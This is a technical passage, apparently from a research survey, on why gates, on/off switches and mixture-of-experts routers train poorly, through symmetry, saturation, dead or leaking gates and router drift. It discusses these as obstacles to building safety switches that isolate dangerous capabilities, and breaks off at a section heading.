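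This loss has a second mirror, the line u = −v. If training starts exactly on it, for example at (0.5, −0.5), u and v both go to zero even without weight decay. Ziyin plots the loss without weight decay and marks both lines as ones SGD cannot leave.

### A measured case: logic gate networks

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a related kind of symmetry can reduce the gradient. It studies image classifiers in which each neuron learns one of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, such as AND or OR. During training, a neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, with weights given by a softmax over 16 learned scores. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

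The 16 functions form eight pairs, each consisting of a function g and its negation 1 − g. When an input changes, the two members of a pair change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The slope of the neuron's output with respect to an input q is therefore

slope = Σ (ωᵢ − ω₋ᵢ)·∂gᵢ/∂q

where the sum runs over the eight pairs, ωᵢ is the weight on a function and ω₋ᵢ is the weight on its negation. If the two weights are 0.07 and 0.06, only the difference of 0.01 gets through. With random starting scores, the differences are as likely to be negative as positive, so the eight terms also tend to cancel one another.

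Backpropagation multiplies these small slopes across layers. Over 40 layers the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴, equivalent to each layer passing on about 14% of the gradient it received.

Rüttgers and colleagues then removed the duplication, so that each neuron stores four numbers instead of 16, one output for each combination of two binary inputs. With this change alone, the gradient still shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶ after 40 layers, because each layer passed back only about 40% of it. With ordinary random starting values, the four outputs cluster around 0.5, so the neuron hardly responds to its inputs. Gradients from different later neurons can also cancel when they combine.

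The networks needed a different starting point as well. Residual initialisation, an earlier proposal, starts every neuron close to the function that simply passes on its first input. In the 16-score version, that function gets a starting score of z and the others get 0. Seven of the eight pairs then cancel exactly, and the remaining pair gives a slope of

(e^z − 1) / (e^z + 15)

At z = 5 this is about 0.90, and at z = 3 about 0.54. After 40 layers, 1.6% of the gradient remains at z = 5 and less than a billionth at z = 3.

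However, a large z makes the neuron slow to become anything other than a pass-through, because softmax scales the gradient of each score by its weight. At z = 5, each of the other 15 functions has a weight of only 0.6%, compared with 2.9% at z = 3. Using four numbers per neuron reduces this problem. In a very deep network, the new version with residual initialisation matched the old version's best accuracy after 26,000 training steps, while the old version took 222,000 to reach it.

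Rüttgers and colleagues argue that a good starting point should favour some functions over their negations, though their own results partly qualify this. In networks whose layers all had the same width, gradients also stayed stable when each neuron started close to a function drawn at random from all 16, including negations. Starting close to a definite function seems to have been enough in those networks. Favouring some functions over their negations matters more when each neuron feeds many later ones.

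This cancellation differs from Ziyin's mirror symmetry, because swapping the weight on a function with the weight on its negation changes the network's output. But the same cancellation could occur in a safety switch. If one branch adds a vector b to the residual stream with weight 0.51 and another subtracts it with weight 0.49, b receives only 2% of the gradient it would get from a single branch with weight 1.

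### When is random initialisation enough?

One objection is that developers already start most parameters at random values, partly to prevent ties. A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on a mirror, and networks trained from scratch learn neurons that differ from one another.

In *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Rastegar (2026) analyses a simplified model with two experts and a router that starts out nearly balanced. If the experts already differ slightly, the router's update has an unstable direction that lines up with the true boundary between the two kinds of input, so a small initial difference can grow into useful specialisation. Random initialisation should be enough to break the symmetry when the data strongly favour specialisation and when decay and gradient noise are weak in comparison.

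A random start doesn't help when the designer copies a trained block, because the copies start with the same values. Even when random values break the tie at the start, decay and gradient noise act throughout training and can restore it. In the example with two numbers, a random start makes no difference once c reaches 1.

Ziyin suggests two lasting remedies. One adds a small, fixed random offset to each symmetric parameter, which removes the symmetry. The other adds independent random noise to every gradient step. The noise from random batches isn't enough because every example's loss has the same symmetry, so no example's gradient can move the parameters off the plane of symmetry.

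Ziyin tested both remedies on a linear model in which every weight was the product of two parameters. Over ten tasks in a row, the number of parameters with a vanishing gradient rose steadily. Either one, with a variance of only 0.0001, reduced that number to the level of an ordinary linear model.

Breaking the tie at random doesn't let a safety designer choose which branch learns the dangerous knowledge. Rastegar points out that relabelling the experts, together with the router's outputs, leaves the predictions unchanged. So a good solution with eight experts has 40,320 equivalent versions, one for each ordering. By the same reasoning, a loss that scores only outputs is equally low whether the dangerous knowledge ends up in the branch the designer named "safe" or in the other one. To control where it goes, the designer has to treat the branches differently on purpose, as *Path-Lock Expert*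 does with its mode labels.

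## What happens when a gate is nearly closed or strictly on/off?

A switch can fail to learn even when its branches differ. In the toy network, its gradient is g(1−g)·(d·b). The sigmoid's slope, g(1−g), is close to zero when g is near 0 or 1, so the gradient can be tiny even when moving the gate would greatly reduce the loss.

### Saturation

When a gate is almost fully open or fully closed, the sigmoid is almost flat and the gate's gradient almost vanishes, which is called saturation. The last column below gives how long a gate takes to become half open under gradient flow if d·b stays at −1, so that the loss favours opening with constant strength.

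| Parameter a | Gate g | Slope g(1−g) | Time to half open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 11 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 158 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

The same numbers apply to closing a gate that starts at +2, +5 or +10. A designer who adds a switch to a finished model may start it almost fully open so that the model works as before. At a = 10, training can barely close the switch, even when closing it would greatly reduce the loss. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) explains that recurrent networks have the same difficulty when a gate must stay near 1 to preserve information over many steps. Softmax also has flat regions, so a router can be slow to recover from extreme scores.

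Adam's rescaling of gradients helps a gate that is saturated on every input. It helps much less when the gate is computed from the input as a = w·h, because all requests share w. Suppose a is −10 for pathogen requests and 0 for cooking requests. If d·b and the size of h are the same for both, a cooking example moves w about 5,500 times as far as a pathogen example, and Adam rescales both together.

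Starting a gate moderately closed does little harm and can help. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) applies one block repeatedly, with a gate that mixes each new state into the old one. Starting the gate at a = −2 keeps about 88% of the old state at each step, so about 13% of the gradient remains on the direct path after 16 steps. With a half-open gate, 0.0015% would remain. The gate's slope at −2 is still 42% of its maximum.

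### Gates that start dead

The gates that received no gradient in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* take a similarity score plus a bias as input. On the Copy task, the score cannot exceed √32, or about 5.66, and the usual starting bias is −ln 1024, or about −6.93. The largest possible input is therefore about −1.27, where ReLU's output and slope are both zero. The table compares this bias with a starting bias of 0. Chance is 0.10 on both tasks.

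| Gate | Copy accuracy, usual bias → 0 | FFT-MNIST accuracy, usual bias → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.102 → 1.000 | 0.314 → 0.674 |
| ReLU with an upper limit | 0.102 → 1.000 | 0.314 → 0.618 |
| Sigmoid | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.498 → 0.516 |

In the FFT-MNIST task, the model has to recognise handwritten digits from their frequencies. Its sequences are shorter, which makes the usual bias less negative and leaves about 1% of the score range above zero, enough for some learning. The FFT-MNIST accuracies come from training images, so they don't measure generalisation. The paper also includes a computer-checked proof that a ReLU gate with a bias as low as the one on Copy has a zero derivative for every parameter that feeds it, including the bias, so the gradient can't raise the bias and revive the gate.

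A gate can also fail to learn if designers start both the gate and its branch's last matrix at zero. Starting either one at zero is enough to add the branch without disturbing the model. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examine the case where both are zero in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. Their branch adds tanh(α)·W·c to the residual stream, where α controls the gate, W is the last matrix and c is the signal. The gradient for W contains the factor tanh(α), and the gradient for α contains W·c. If α and W both start at zero, both gradients are zero, so neither parameter can ever change, and weight decay leaves them at zero too.

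In their news-classification test, the branch's gradient was exactly 0 when the gate and the branch both started at zero, compared with 2.1 to 7.4 in the other three set-ups. Accuracy over three runs was still 0.277, 0.607 and 0.557, because a second path into the model kept training. Someone who saw only the 0.607 run might not notice that the branch wasn't learning. *Exact Network Surgery* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the same zero gradient occurs in networks that grow during training, and recommends a zero gate with a randomly initialised branch. That combination preserves the model's behaviour at the start, and it began learning within two training steps.

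A poor starting point can hinder training without stopping it completely. In *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026), adding a bias to a gate in a recurrent model cut the model's accuracy from 83.6% to 32.7% when training began from random values. Adding the same bias to an already trained model did no harm, and accuracy after further training was 99.4%, compared with 97.2% without the bias. So the model with the bias had good settings, but training from scratch often failed to find them.

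### Why a strict on/off gate has no slope

A strict gate outputs h = 1 if a is above zero and h = 0 otherwise. The readable bit in the Safe Transformer is such a gate. Small changes in a usually leave h unchanged. For example, moving a from −0.3 to −0.2 keeps h at 0. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where h jumps and the slope is undefined, so backpropagation passes no gradient to a.

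Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compare ways around this. One is to make the gate random, so that it opens with probability p = sigmoid(a). If L(1) and L(0) are the losses with the gate open and closed, the average loss is p·L(1) + (1−p)·L(0), which is smooth in a. Its gradient is

p(1−p)·(L(1) − L(0))

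In the toy network, when refusal is the correct response, the loss is 1.313 with the gate open and 0.313 with it closed, a difference of 1. At p = 0.1, the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, so a training step closes the gate further.

Calculating this exactly requires running the network with the gate in both positions. With 20 gates there are about a million combinations, so training relies on estimates from one random draw at a time. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true gradient, and its variance measures how much it varies from draw to draw. The figures below are calculated for this one gate at p = 0.1.

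| Estimate | Average (true value 0.090) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| Score-function, best baseline | 0.090 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.38 |

### Score-function estimates

The score-function estimate, or REINFORCE, doesn't need a slope through the gate. It draws h, runs the network and multiplies the resulting loss by h − p. In the example, an open gate gives 0.9 × 1.313 = 1.182 and a closed gate gives −0.1 × 0.313 = −0.031. Since the gate opens one time in ten, the average is 0.09, which is exactly the true gradient. But nine draws in ten have the wrong sign, and it takes about 16 draws to bring the noise in their average down to the size of the gradient.

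Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged and can reduce its variance. Bengio and colleagues derive the best baseline, which here is 1.213. Both draws then give exactly 0.09, so the variance is zero, but only because there is one gate and one example. In a real network the loss also varies with the text and with every other gate, and a constant can't remove that noise.

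In a test on handwritten digits, Bengio and colleagues trained 2,000 gates, each open about 10% of the time. With score-function estimates, the gating part needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than that of the rest of the network. It still learned, and the network's test error was 1.89%.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the hard value going forward and a smooth one going back:

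1. Draw h as 0 or 1 and run the network with that value.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to h, as if h could vary continuously.
3. Multiply by p(1−p), as if h had been the smooth value p.

In the example, the slope in step 2 is 0.538 if the gate is closed and 1.462 if it is open. Multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.048 or 0.132, with an average of 0.057. The estimate is steady and has the right sign but is 37% too small. Bengio and colleagues got better results by leaving out step 3, which also removes the factor that causes saturation. This version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of all the gates they compared.

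*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method to find which components of a language model produce refusals. It attaches an on/off mask to each component and trains the masks. Because it keeps the sigmoid's slope and starts every mask near 1, too large a starting parameter would saturate the sigmoid and freeze the mask.

The bias comes from replacing L(1) − L(0) with the slope at one end, which is accurate only if the loss follows a straight line between the two settings. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) reports that the method fails on the loss (h − C)² with C close to 0.5. If C = 0.49, the loss is 0.2401 when the gate is closed and 0.2601 when it is open, so the gate should close. But the average slope in step 2 is 2p − 0.98, which is negative whenever p is below 0.49. At p = 0.3, the estimator therefore pushes the gate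 toward open, and training settles at p = 0.49.

Bengio and colleagues write that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer, but in this example the sign is wrong even though there is only one gate. This happens because the loss is lowest when the gate is half open, a setting that a strict gate doesn't have. The same could easily happen with a safety switch, for instance if opening a branch slightly helps with ordinary text but opening it fully does harm.

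*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) introduces a refinement called ReinMax, which approximates the difference to second order. For a single gate, this amounts on average to using the mean of the slopes at the two ends, (−0.98 + 1.02)/2 = 0.02. This equals the true difference, so ReinMax would close the gate.

### Relaxed gates

Another approach trains a soft gate that behaves almost like a hard one. For a single gate, the Gumbel-softmax method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes

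s = sigmoid((a + ln r − ln(1−r)) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how soft the gate is. As τ approaches zero, s approaches 1 with probability sigmoid(a) and 0 otherwise. At any positive τ, s is a smooth function of a, so ordinary backpropagation works.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the soft gate's average loss but biased for the hard gate's. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the bias from about 6% to 3% but makes the standard deviation nearly five times as large. At 0.1, most draws land where the sigmoid is flat and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while a few land where its slope is up to 2.5.

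*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) recommends starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small, nonzero value. In experiments for *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023), gradients diverged when the temperature fell too far, and even at higher temperatures occasional gradient spikes had to be clipped.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, 2017) introduces the hard-concrete gate, which, unlike a Gumbel-softmax gate, can reach exactly 0 or 1. It stretches the sampled value s to a slightly wider range, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. For example, s = 0.05 becomes −0.04 and clips to 0. Clipped draws have no gradient, but the gate can still learn because the noise makes other draws land between 0 and 1, where there is a gradient. If the deployed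 gate is strictly on/off, the hard-concrete gradient has the same kind of bias as the Gumbel-softmax gradient.

After training, the usual formula drops the noise, then stretches and clips sigmoid(a). With this range, the gate closes completely once a falls below about −2.4, well before the sigmoid becomes flat.

### Soft in training, hard in deployment

A model trained with a soft gate can also behave differently when deployed with a hard one. Suppose the toy branch has grown to b = (0, 5) and the soft gate is at 0.4 for a harmless request. Then u = (1, 2) and the model complies with probability 0.73. Rounding the gate to 0 for deployment lowers that probability to 0.27, even though the training loss looked fine.

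The cut-off for rounding also matters. Bengio and colleagues wanted gates to be open 10% of the time. A cut-off of 0.5 did not achieve this, so they tuned the cut-off after training. *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) warns that the soft values can stay high while an overly strict cut-off closes nearly every gate, and recommends logging both. In a safety switch, the cut-off would determine which requests reach the dangerous branch, but the training loss would not have measured its effect.

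Using hard values in the forward pass during training avoids most of the mismatch. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this with random noise in logic gate networks and finds that it substantially reduces the mismatch, though it may slow training slightly. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes that even without a mismatch, choosing the most likely setting for each gate may not give the best combination.

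### Closed gates that leak

Many language models contain gates that never shut fully. Their feed-forward layers use SiLU or GELU, smooth functions whose outputs are negative for negative inputs, with minimums of −0.278 and −0.170 respectively. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) calls a gate closed when its input is zero or negative, and reports that 62–83% of gates were closed at any given token. A neuron behind a closed gate still passes on a small negative multiple of its signal.

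These leaks add up. In ten models, each layer partly counteracted what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. Closed neurons whose output weights point along their input weights accounted for 71–140% of this damping (the share can exceed 100% because some open neurons have the opposite effect). When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed neurons' values to zero one layer at a time, the damping fell from 0.336 to −0.010 in one model and from 0.497 to −0.032 in another.

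The models had also come to depend on the leaks. Gradually removing them during further training raised the two models' losses by 0.165 and 0.341.

A safety switch built with SiLU would have the same leak, though none of these gates was a safety switch. At SiLU's lowest point, a "closed" gate would send the dangerous branch through at 28% strength with the sign reversed, and a later layer could flip the sign back and amplify the signal. A sigmoid gate leaks less, about 0.7% at a = −5, but normalisation can restore even that to full size if nothing else is added first. To remove a capability, a gate has to output exactly zero, and the model has to have trained with it at zero.

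### The cost of a larger gradient

Giving a gate more gradient can destabilise the rest of the model. *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (Singh, 2026) studied a deep-equilibrium model, which applies one layer repeatedly until its state stops changing. The model used a gate to help compute the starting state, and replacing the single gate value with a separate value for each entry raised the gradient reaching that part of the network from 0.0027 to 0.026. The solver then stopped converging, and its average remaining error rose from 0.09 to 29.1. In one closely monitored run, accuracy fell from 92% to 62% before partly recovering.

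An ordinary transformer has no such solver, so this failure doesn't carry over directly, though the misleading measurements might. A small classifier trained on the unsettled states reached 88.9% accuracy, which would have looked like success if no one had checked whether the solver had converged.

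## What do mixture-of-experts routers learn?

A strict on/off gate passes no gradient back to its own setting, yet developers routinely train routers that make hard choices. This works because a router also gives each expert it picks a continuous weight, which gradients can pass through. Routers are therefore the largest source of evidence on whether ordinary training can teach a network to use a switch, although none of the routers discussed here were built for safety.

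### The router's gradient

A top-k router picks the k experts with the highest scores z for a token. In a common version, softmax then turns those k scores into weights g that add up to 1. The layer's output o is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs E, each multiplied by its weight.

Let d be the gradient of the loss at o, and let uⱼ = −d·Eⱼ be the usefulness of expert j. Usefulness is positive when adding a little more of the expert's output would lower the loss.

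If the score of a chosen expert rises by ε, its weight rises and the other weights fall, so o moves by ε·gⱼ·(Eⱼ − o). Taking the dot product with d and dividing by ε gives

dL/dzⱼ = −gⱼ·(uⱼ − ū)

where ū is the weighted average usefulness of the chosen experts. A training step therefore raises the scores of chosen experts that are more useful than this average and lowers the scores of the others. An expert that the router didn't pick contributes nothing to o, so its score has a gradient of zero. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the same formula.

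Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. As in the toy network, the two entries of each output are the scores for refusing and complying, and the correct response is refusal.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Usefulness | Change in score (step size 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.75 | (0, 1) | −0.62 | −0.23 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.62 | +0.23 |
| C | −0.1 | not picked | (3, 0) | 1.87 | 0 |
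| D | −1 | not picked | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The layer outputs (0.25, 0.75), so the model refuses with probability 0.38 and the loss is 0.974. Expert C is by far the most useful, and picking it instead of B would cut the loss to 0.731. But the training step raises B's score and leaves C's unchanged, so B's lead over C grows from 0.1 to 0.33.

C's score can still change indirectly. The router has one learned vector per expert and uses it for every token, so a token that goes to C changes C's score on other tokens. Some models apply softmax to all the scores before picking experts and don't rescale the weights afterwards. In those models, C's score does receive a gradient, but the gradient doesn't contain C's output, so it can't reflect how useful C would have been.

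When k = 1 and the weights are rescaled, even the chosen expert gets no signal, because its weight is always 1 and its usefulness always equals the average.

### Collapse and recovery

The gradient for an expert's parameters is also proportional to its weight. In the example, A's output receives three times as much gradient as B's, and C and D receive none from this token. An expert with a higher router score gets more training, which tends to make it more useful and raise its score further. If developers do nothing to counter this, the router usually sends most tokens to a few experts, as *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) describes.

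A neglected expert can recover if it becomes the better choice, but it may take a long time. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse routers that apply softmax to all experts. For two experts under gradient flow, let p be the probability of the neglected expert and Δ its advantage in usefulness. Then

dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)²·Δ

The factor p(1−p) appears twice, once because a small probability weakens the gradient that reaches the scores, and again because a given change in the scores barely moves a small probability. A saturated gate changes slowly for the same two reasons.

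If Δ stays constant, recovery from a small starting probability e takes time proportional to 1/e. The times below are for Δ = 1.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 506 |

Starting from 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as long as starting from 0.01.

With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the least useful of the other experts have the largest weights, the router shifts weight away from them, and some of it goes to the neglected expert. Recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, so starting from 0.001 takes about one and a half times as long as starting from 0.01. Top-k routing can be worse than either case because an expert outside the top k gets no direct signal.

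Xu and colleagues also experimented on small transformers with eight experts per layer and k = 2, trained on news text without load balancing. They lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, then trained two copies of the model from the same state on the same batches. In one copy, they removed part of the router's gradient by giving the suppressed expert and its main competitor the same gradient on the type of news where the suppressed expert was strongest.

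An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row. Removing the signal delayed recovery by an average of 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58), from a baseline of 796. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps. In both settings, the share of experts that recovered within 1,024 steps fell by 8.6 percentage points.

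A neglected expert recovers faster when the router can learn which kind of text suits it, but the effect is modest, and most of the recovery didn't depend on this signal. The experiments don't test the 1/e law, which Xu and colleagues checked only in numerical simulations of the equations.

### What load balancing optimises

Developers usually prevent collapse by encouraging the router to use all experts equally. The standard auxiliary loss for this is

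N·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of assignments that expert i receives in a batch, and Pᵢ is its average softmax probability. The loss is 1 when use is perfectly even and higher when the experts with large loads also have high probabilities.

The share fᵢ comes from a hard choice and has no slope, so the gradient passes through the probabilities. For a single token, the resulting push on expert j's score is proportional to

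pⱼ·(f̄ − fⱼ)

where f̄ is the average load, weighted by this token's probabilities. This has the same form as the router's gradient from the main loss, with low load in place of usefulness. It does reach experts that the router didn't pick. In the four-expert example, if A and B each receive half of all assignments, the push is +0.065 on C and +0.026 on D. C would have produced the right answer and D outputs nothing, but the loss takes no account of that. C gets the larger push only because its probability is already higher.

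Bias-based balancing instead adjusts a correction to each expert's score, like the one in Kimi K3's router. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) train a version in which the correction rises by a fixed amount after each step if the expert received less than an even share of tokens, and falls if it received more. With their increment of 0.001, expert C would overcome its gap of 0.33 within about 330 steps if the scores stayed the same. It would then receive an ordinary gradient and could prove useful. But the correction gives C the tokens for which it was already closest to being selected, regardless of which tokens a designer intended for it.

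A third common term, the router z-loss, keeps training numerically stable by penalising large scores. It is the square of the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. The scores (0, −10, −10, −10) have a z-loss of almost zero, even though they leave three of the four experts practically unused.

Balancing can also make routing less specific. Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from the same starting point, one with the balancing loss and one with bias-based balancing. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between different experts' router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with bias-based balancing. They attribute this difference to the loss pulling every router vector along the direction of every token. The first model also used the z-loss, so the balancing loss may not explain the whole difference.

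The number of tokens over which a developer balances also affects whether experts specialise. If a model balances within each sequence, it has to spread a German article evenly over all its experts, so no expert can specialise in German. Falke and colleagues varied the balancing span in 98 training configurations. Balancing over more sequences allowed experts to specialise while still sharing the work, and the choice of balancing method made little difference.

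Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They prove, for a simplified model, that minimising a balancing loss makes the router ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common. In a batch drawn from one document about pathogens, that would include the topic. Balancing within single documents would therefore train the router to ignore the topic, when a safety designer would want the router to respond to it.

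### Topic, token or geometry?

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some think experts cover broad subjects such as coding or biology, while others think they mostly handle surface features of the text. The paper argues that experts perform narrow tasks, often within one subject. For example, it labels one expert in the open model OLMoE as handling patent and legal citations. Other experts deal with word forms, grammar or formatting.

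*RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a typical expert covers a scattered collection of small topics. If so, a label based on the most striking examples could be correct but incomplete. Turning off an expert labelled "pathogens" might also remove unrelated abilities, and other experts might still hold knowledge about pathogens.

Some of the apparent specialisation by subject comes from vocabulary. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares which neurons inside the experts matter most for different kinds of text. In OLMoE, the overlap in these neurons between subjects was 23.68% over all tokens, but 48.24% when the comparison included only token types that appeared in every subject. The rest of the specialisation comes from context, since the same token still selected different neurons in different subjects.

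Wang and colleagues give a more basic explanation. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar internal vectors get similar scores and usually go to the same experts. The apparent specialisation therefore comes from how the rest of the network arranges its internal vectors. In one test, the first layer sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where the vectors contain more context.

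They also found patterns that would make a safety expert hard to audit. The experts a model used while reading a prompt didn't predict which ones it used while writing the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes activated almost the same experts, yet experts that were inactive during reading still mattered once the model started writing. A developer who checked only the prompt could wrongly conclude that a dangerous expert would stay inactive during the answer.

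An expert's training history helps explain how these patterns form. Ahrac and colleagues show that when a token goes to an expert, the gradients for that expert's router vector and input weights both point along the token's internal vector. Over time, the router vector and input weights both accumulate a record of the tokens the expert has processed. In three trained models, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the chosen expert, as this account predicts.

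To test how much of routing this explains, they replaced the learned router with a simple rule. Each expert keeps a running average of the vectors it has processed, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, with a correction for load. The rule uses no gradient training, but perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router (15.40 compared with 15.01). The gap was largest on the rarest tokens. A router trained in the usual way therefore seems mostly to group similar tokens together. If text about making vaccines and text about making weapons have similar internal vectors, such a router would tend to send them to the same experts, although a safety designer would want to separate them.

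### Learned routing compared with fixed and ideal routing

If a model could do well with arbitrary routing, training would do little to make its routing meaningful. Hash routing, from the early 2020s, tests this by assigning tokens to experts with a fixed rule based on the token's identity. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes a similar small-scale comparison between models that learned modular addition with a learned router and models that learned it with a fixed random router.

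All five models with learned routing solved the task, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. Four of the five with random routing also solved it, but typically needed about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still performing at chance after 40,000. Learned routing made training faster and more reliable, but the experts could usually adapt to arbitrary assignments.

Learned routing can also improve accuracy. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) found that it beat weighting all experts equally on four small image and regression tasks. On one of them, adding a router improved performance by 20%.

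They also separated the training signals for routers and experts. The loss of a combined prediction equals the weighted average loss of the individual experts minus a measure of how much they disagree. Veselý and Jitaru never trained the experts on the disagreement term, and varied only whether they trained the routers on it. Training the routers on it improved performance by about 5% on average on three of the four tasks, and most of the gain came from more accurate individual experts. Changing only the router's gradient changed what the experts learned, because the router controls how strongly each expert trains on each example. A safety designer therefore can't treat the router's training as separate from the training of the expert behind it.

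A router can also provably discover real structure in data. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) study inputs that come from several clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. They add a shared component whose effects cancel across clusters, which makes the problem especially hard for a single ordinary network. They prove that such a network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds.

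In Kawata and colleagues' account, random starting weights make some experts slightly better suited to one cluster. Those experts improve on that cluster first, and the router then learns to recognise the cluster from the difference in the experts' performance. To prove this, they train the experts and the router in separate phases, restart the experts in between, and construct the clusters to be clearly separated. The result shows that routing can find a division that helps prediction, but the random starting weights determine which expert gets which cluster.

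*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that routing works best when its regions match those where different experts perform well. A router with linear scores can separate regions only with flat boundaries. If dangerous requests occupied a curved or scattered region of the model's internal space, a single linear router couldn't isolate them with one expert, even with perfect training.

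Learned routers often miss the ideal division of work between modules when that division is known. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) compared modular networks trained in the usual way with modular networks given the correct routing, using synthetic tasks governed by several rules. The networks trained in the usual way usually beat networks without modules by only a small margin. They fell well short of the networks given the correct routing, especially when there were many rules.

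Falke and colleagues found a similar gap with natural text. They trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. Their reference router reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. It sent about half of the tokens, those most typical of one language, to that language's experts and let the model route the rest freely. This gave a lower validation loss than any learned router they tested. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the highest loss, because digits, punctuation and many names don't belong to one language.

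The eight languages were about as easy to tell apart as natural text can be, and dividing them correctly lowered the loss. A safety designer would usually face a harder case, in which harmful and harmless text use the same vocabulary and separating them might not improve prediction.

Prediction can even improve when the router departs from the designer's division. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) compares three ways of routing in a model that both interprets and generates images. One router, trained with an auxiliary loss based on task labels, picked the experts for the labelled task about 76% of the time. It scored 87.2 and 0.76 on tests of image understanding and image generation, respectively. Routing that always followed the labels scored 86.8 and 0.74, and a standard top-2 router scored 84.6 and 0.63. Picking the wrong group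 of experts about 24% of the time did no harm here, but in a safety switch it could send many dangerous requests past the intended expert.

### Router drift in reinforcement learning

A router that works after pretraining can change during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares two runs of a large model, one with a trainable router and one with a frozen router. With the trainable router, the share of experts in one layer that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. The busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average.

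The developers then restored the router's original parameters and left everything else unchanged. The load returned almost to its initial balance, so the router had caused the collapse, and they decided to freeze it for reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores stayed the same after the router was restored. This is worrying for safety because it means routing can change drastically without affecting ordinary evaluation scores, and a safety expert could be among the experts that stop receiving tokens.

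Jin and colleagues use the term router drift for a different mismatch. Developers often generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two may send the same token to different experts. Rounding differences can cause this even when both programs have the same parameters. The mismatch grows when training continues on answers from an older version of the model. Rastegar shows that a small shift in a router's boundary affects only inputs close to a tie between experts, so a model with many near-ties is more prone to these mismatches.

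The mismatch matters because the experts that produced an answer may not be the ones that are updated on it. Jin and colleagues point out that output probabilities can't reliably reveal this, since two experts with the same output give the same probabilities even though only one receives the gradient.

One remedy records which experts generated each answer and reuses them in training. Jin and colleagues show that this withholds the gradient from experts the current router would have picked, and *PR2* (2026) adds that the recorded choices become outdated as the router changes. Jin and colleagues instead discard the 8% of answers with the largest routing mismatch. When generation and training ran independently, adding this filter to an existing correction for outdated answers raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 65.0% to 71.2%. Without any correction, training collapsed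 after about 100 steps.

Collapse can have several causes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, also lists routers that favor a few experts too strongly, and names unstable corrections for outdated answers as the most common cause. A developer who saw a safety expert fall out of use would have to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Naming one expert "the safety expert"

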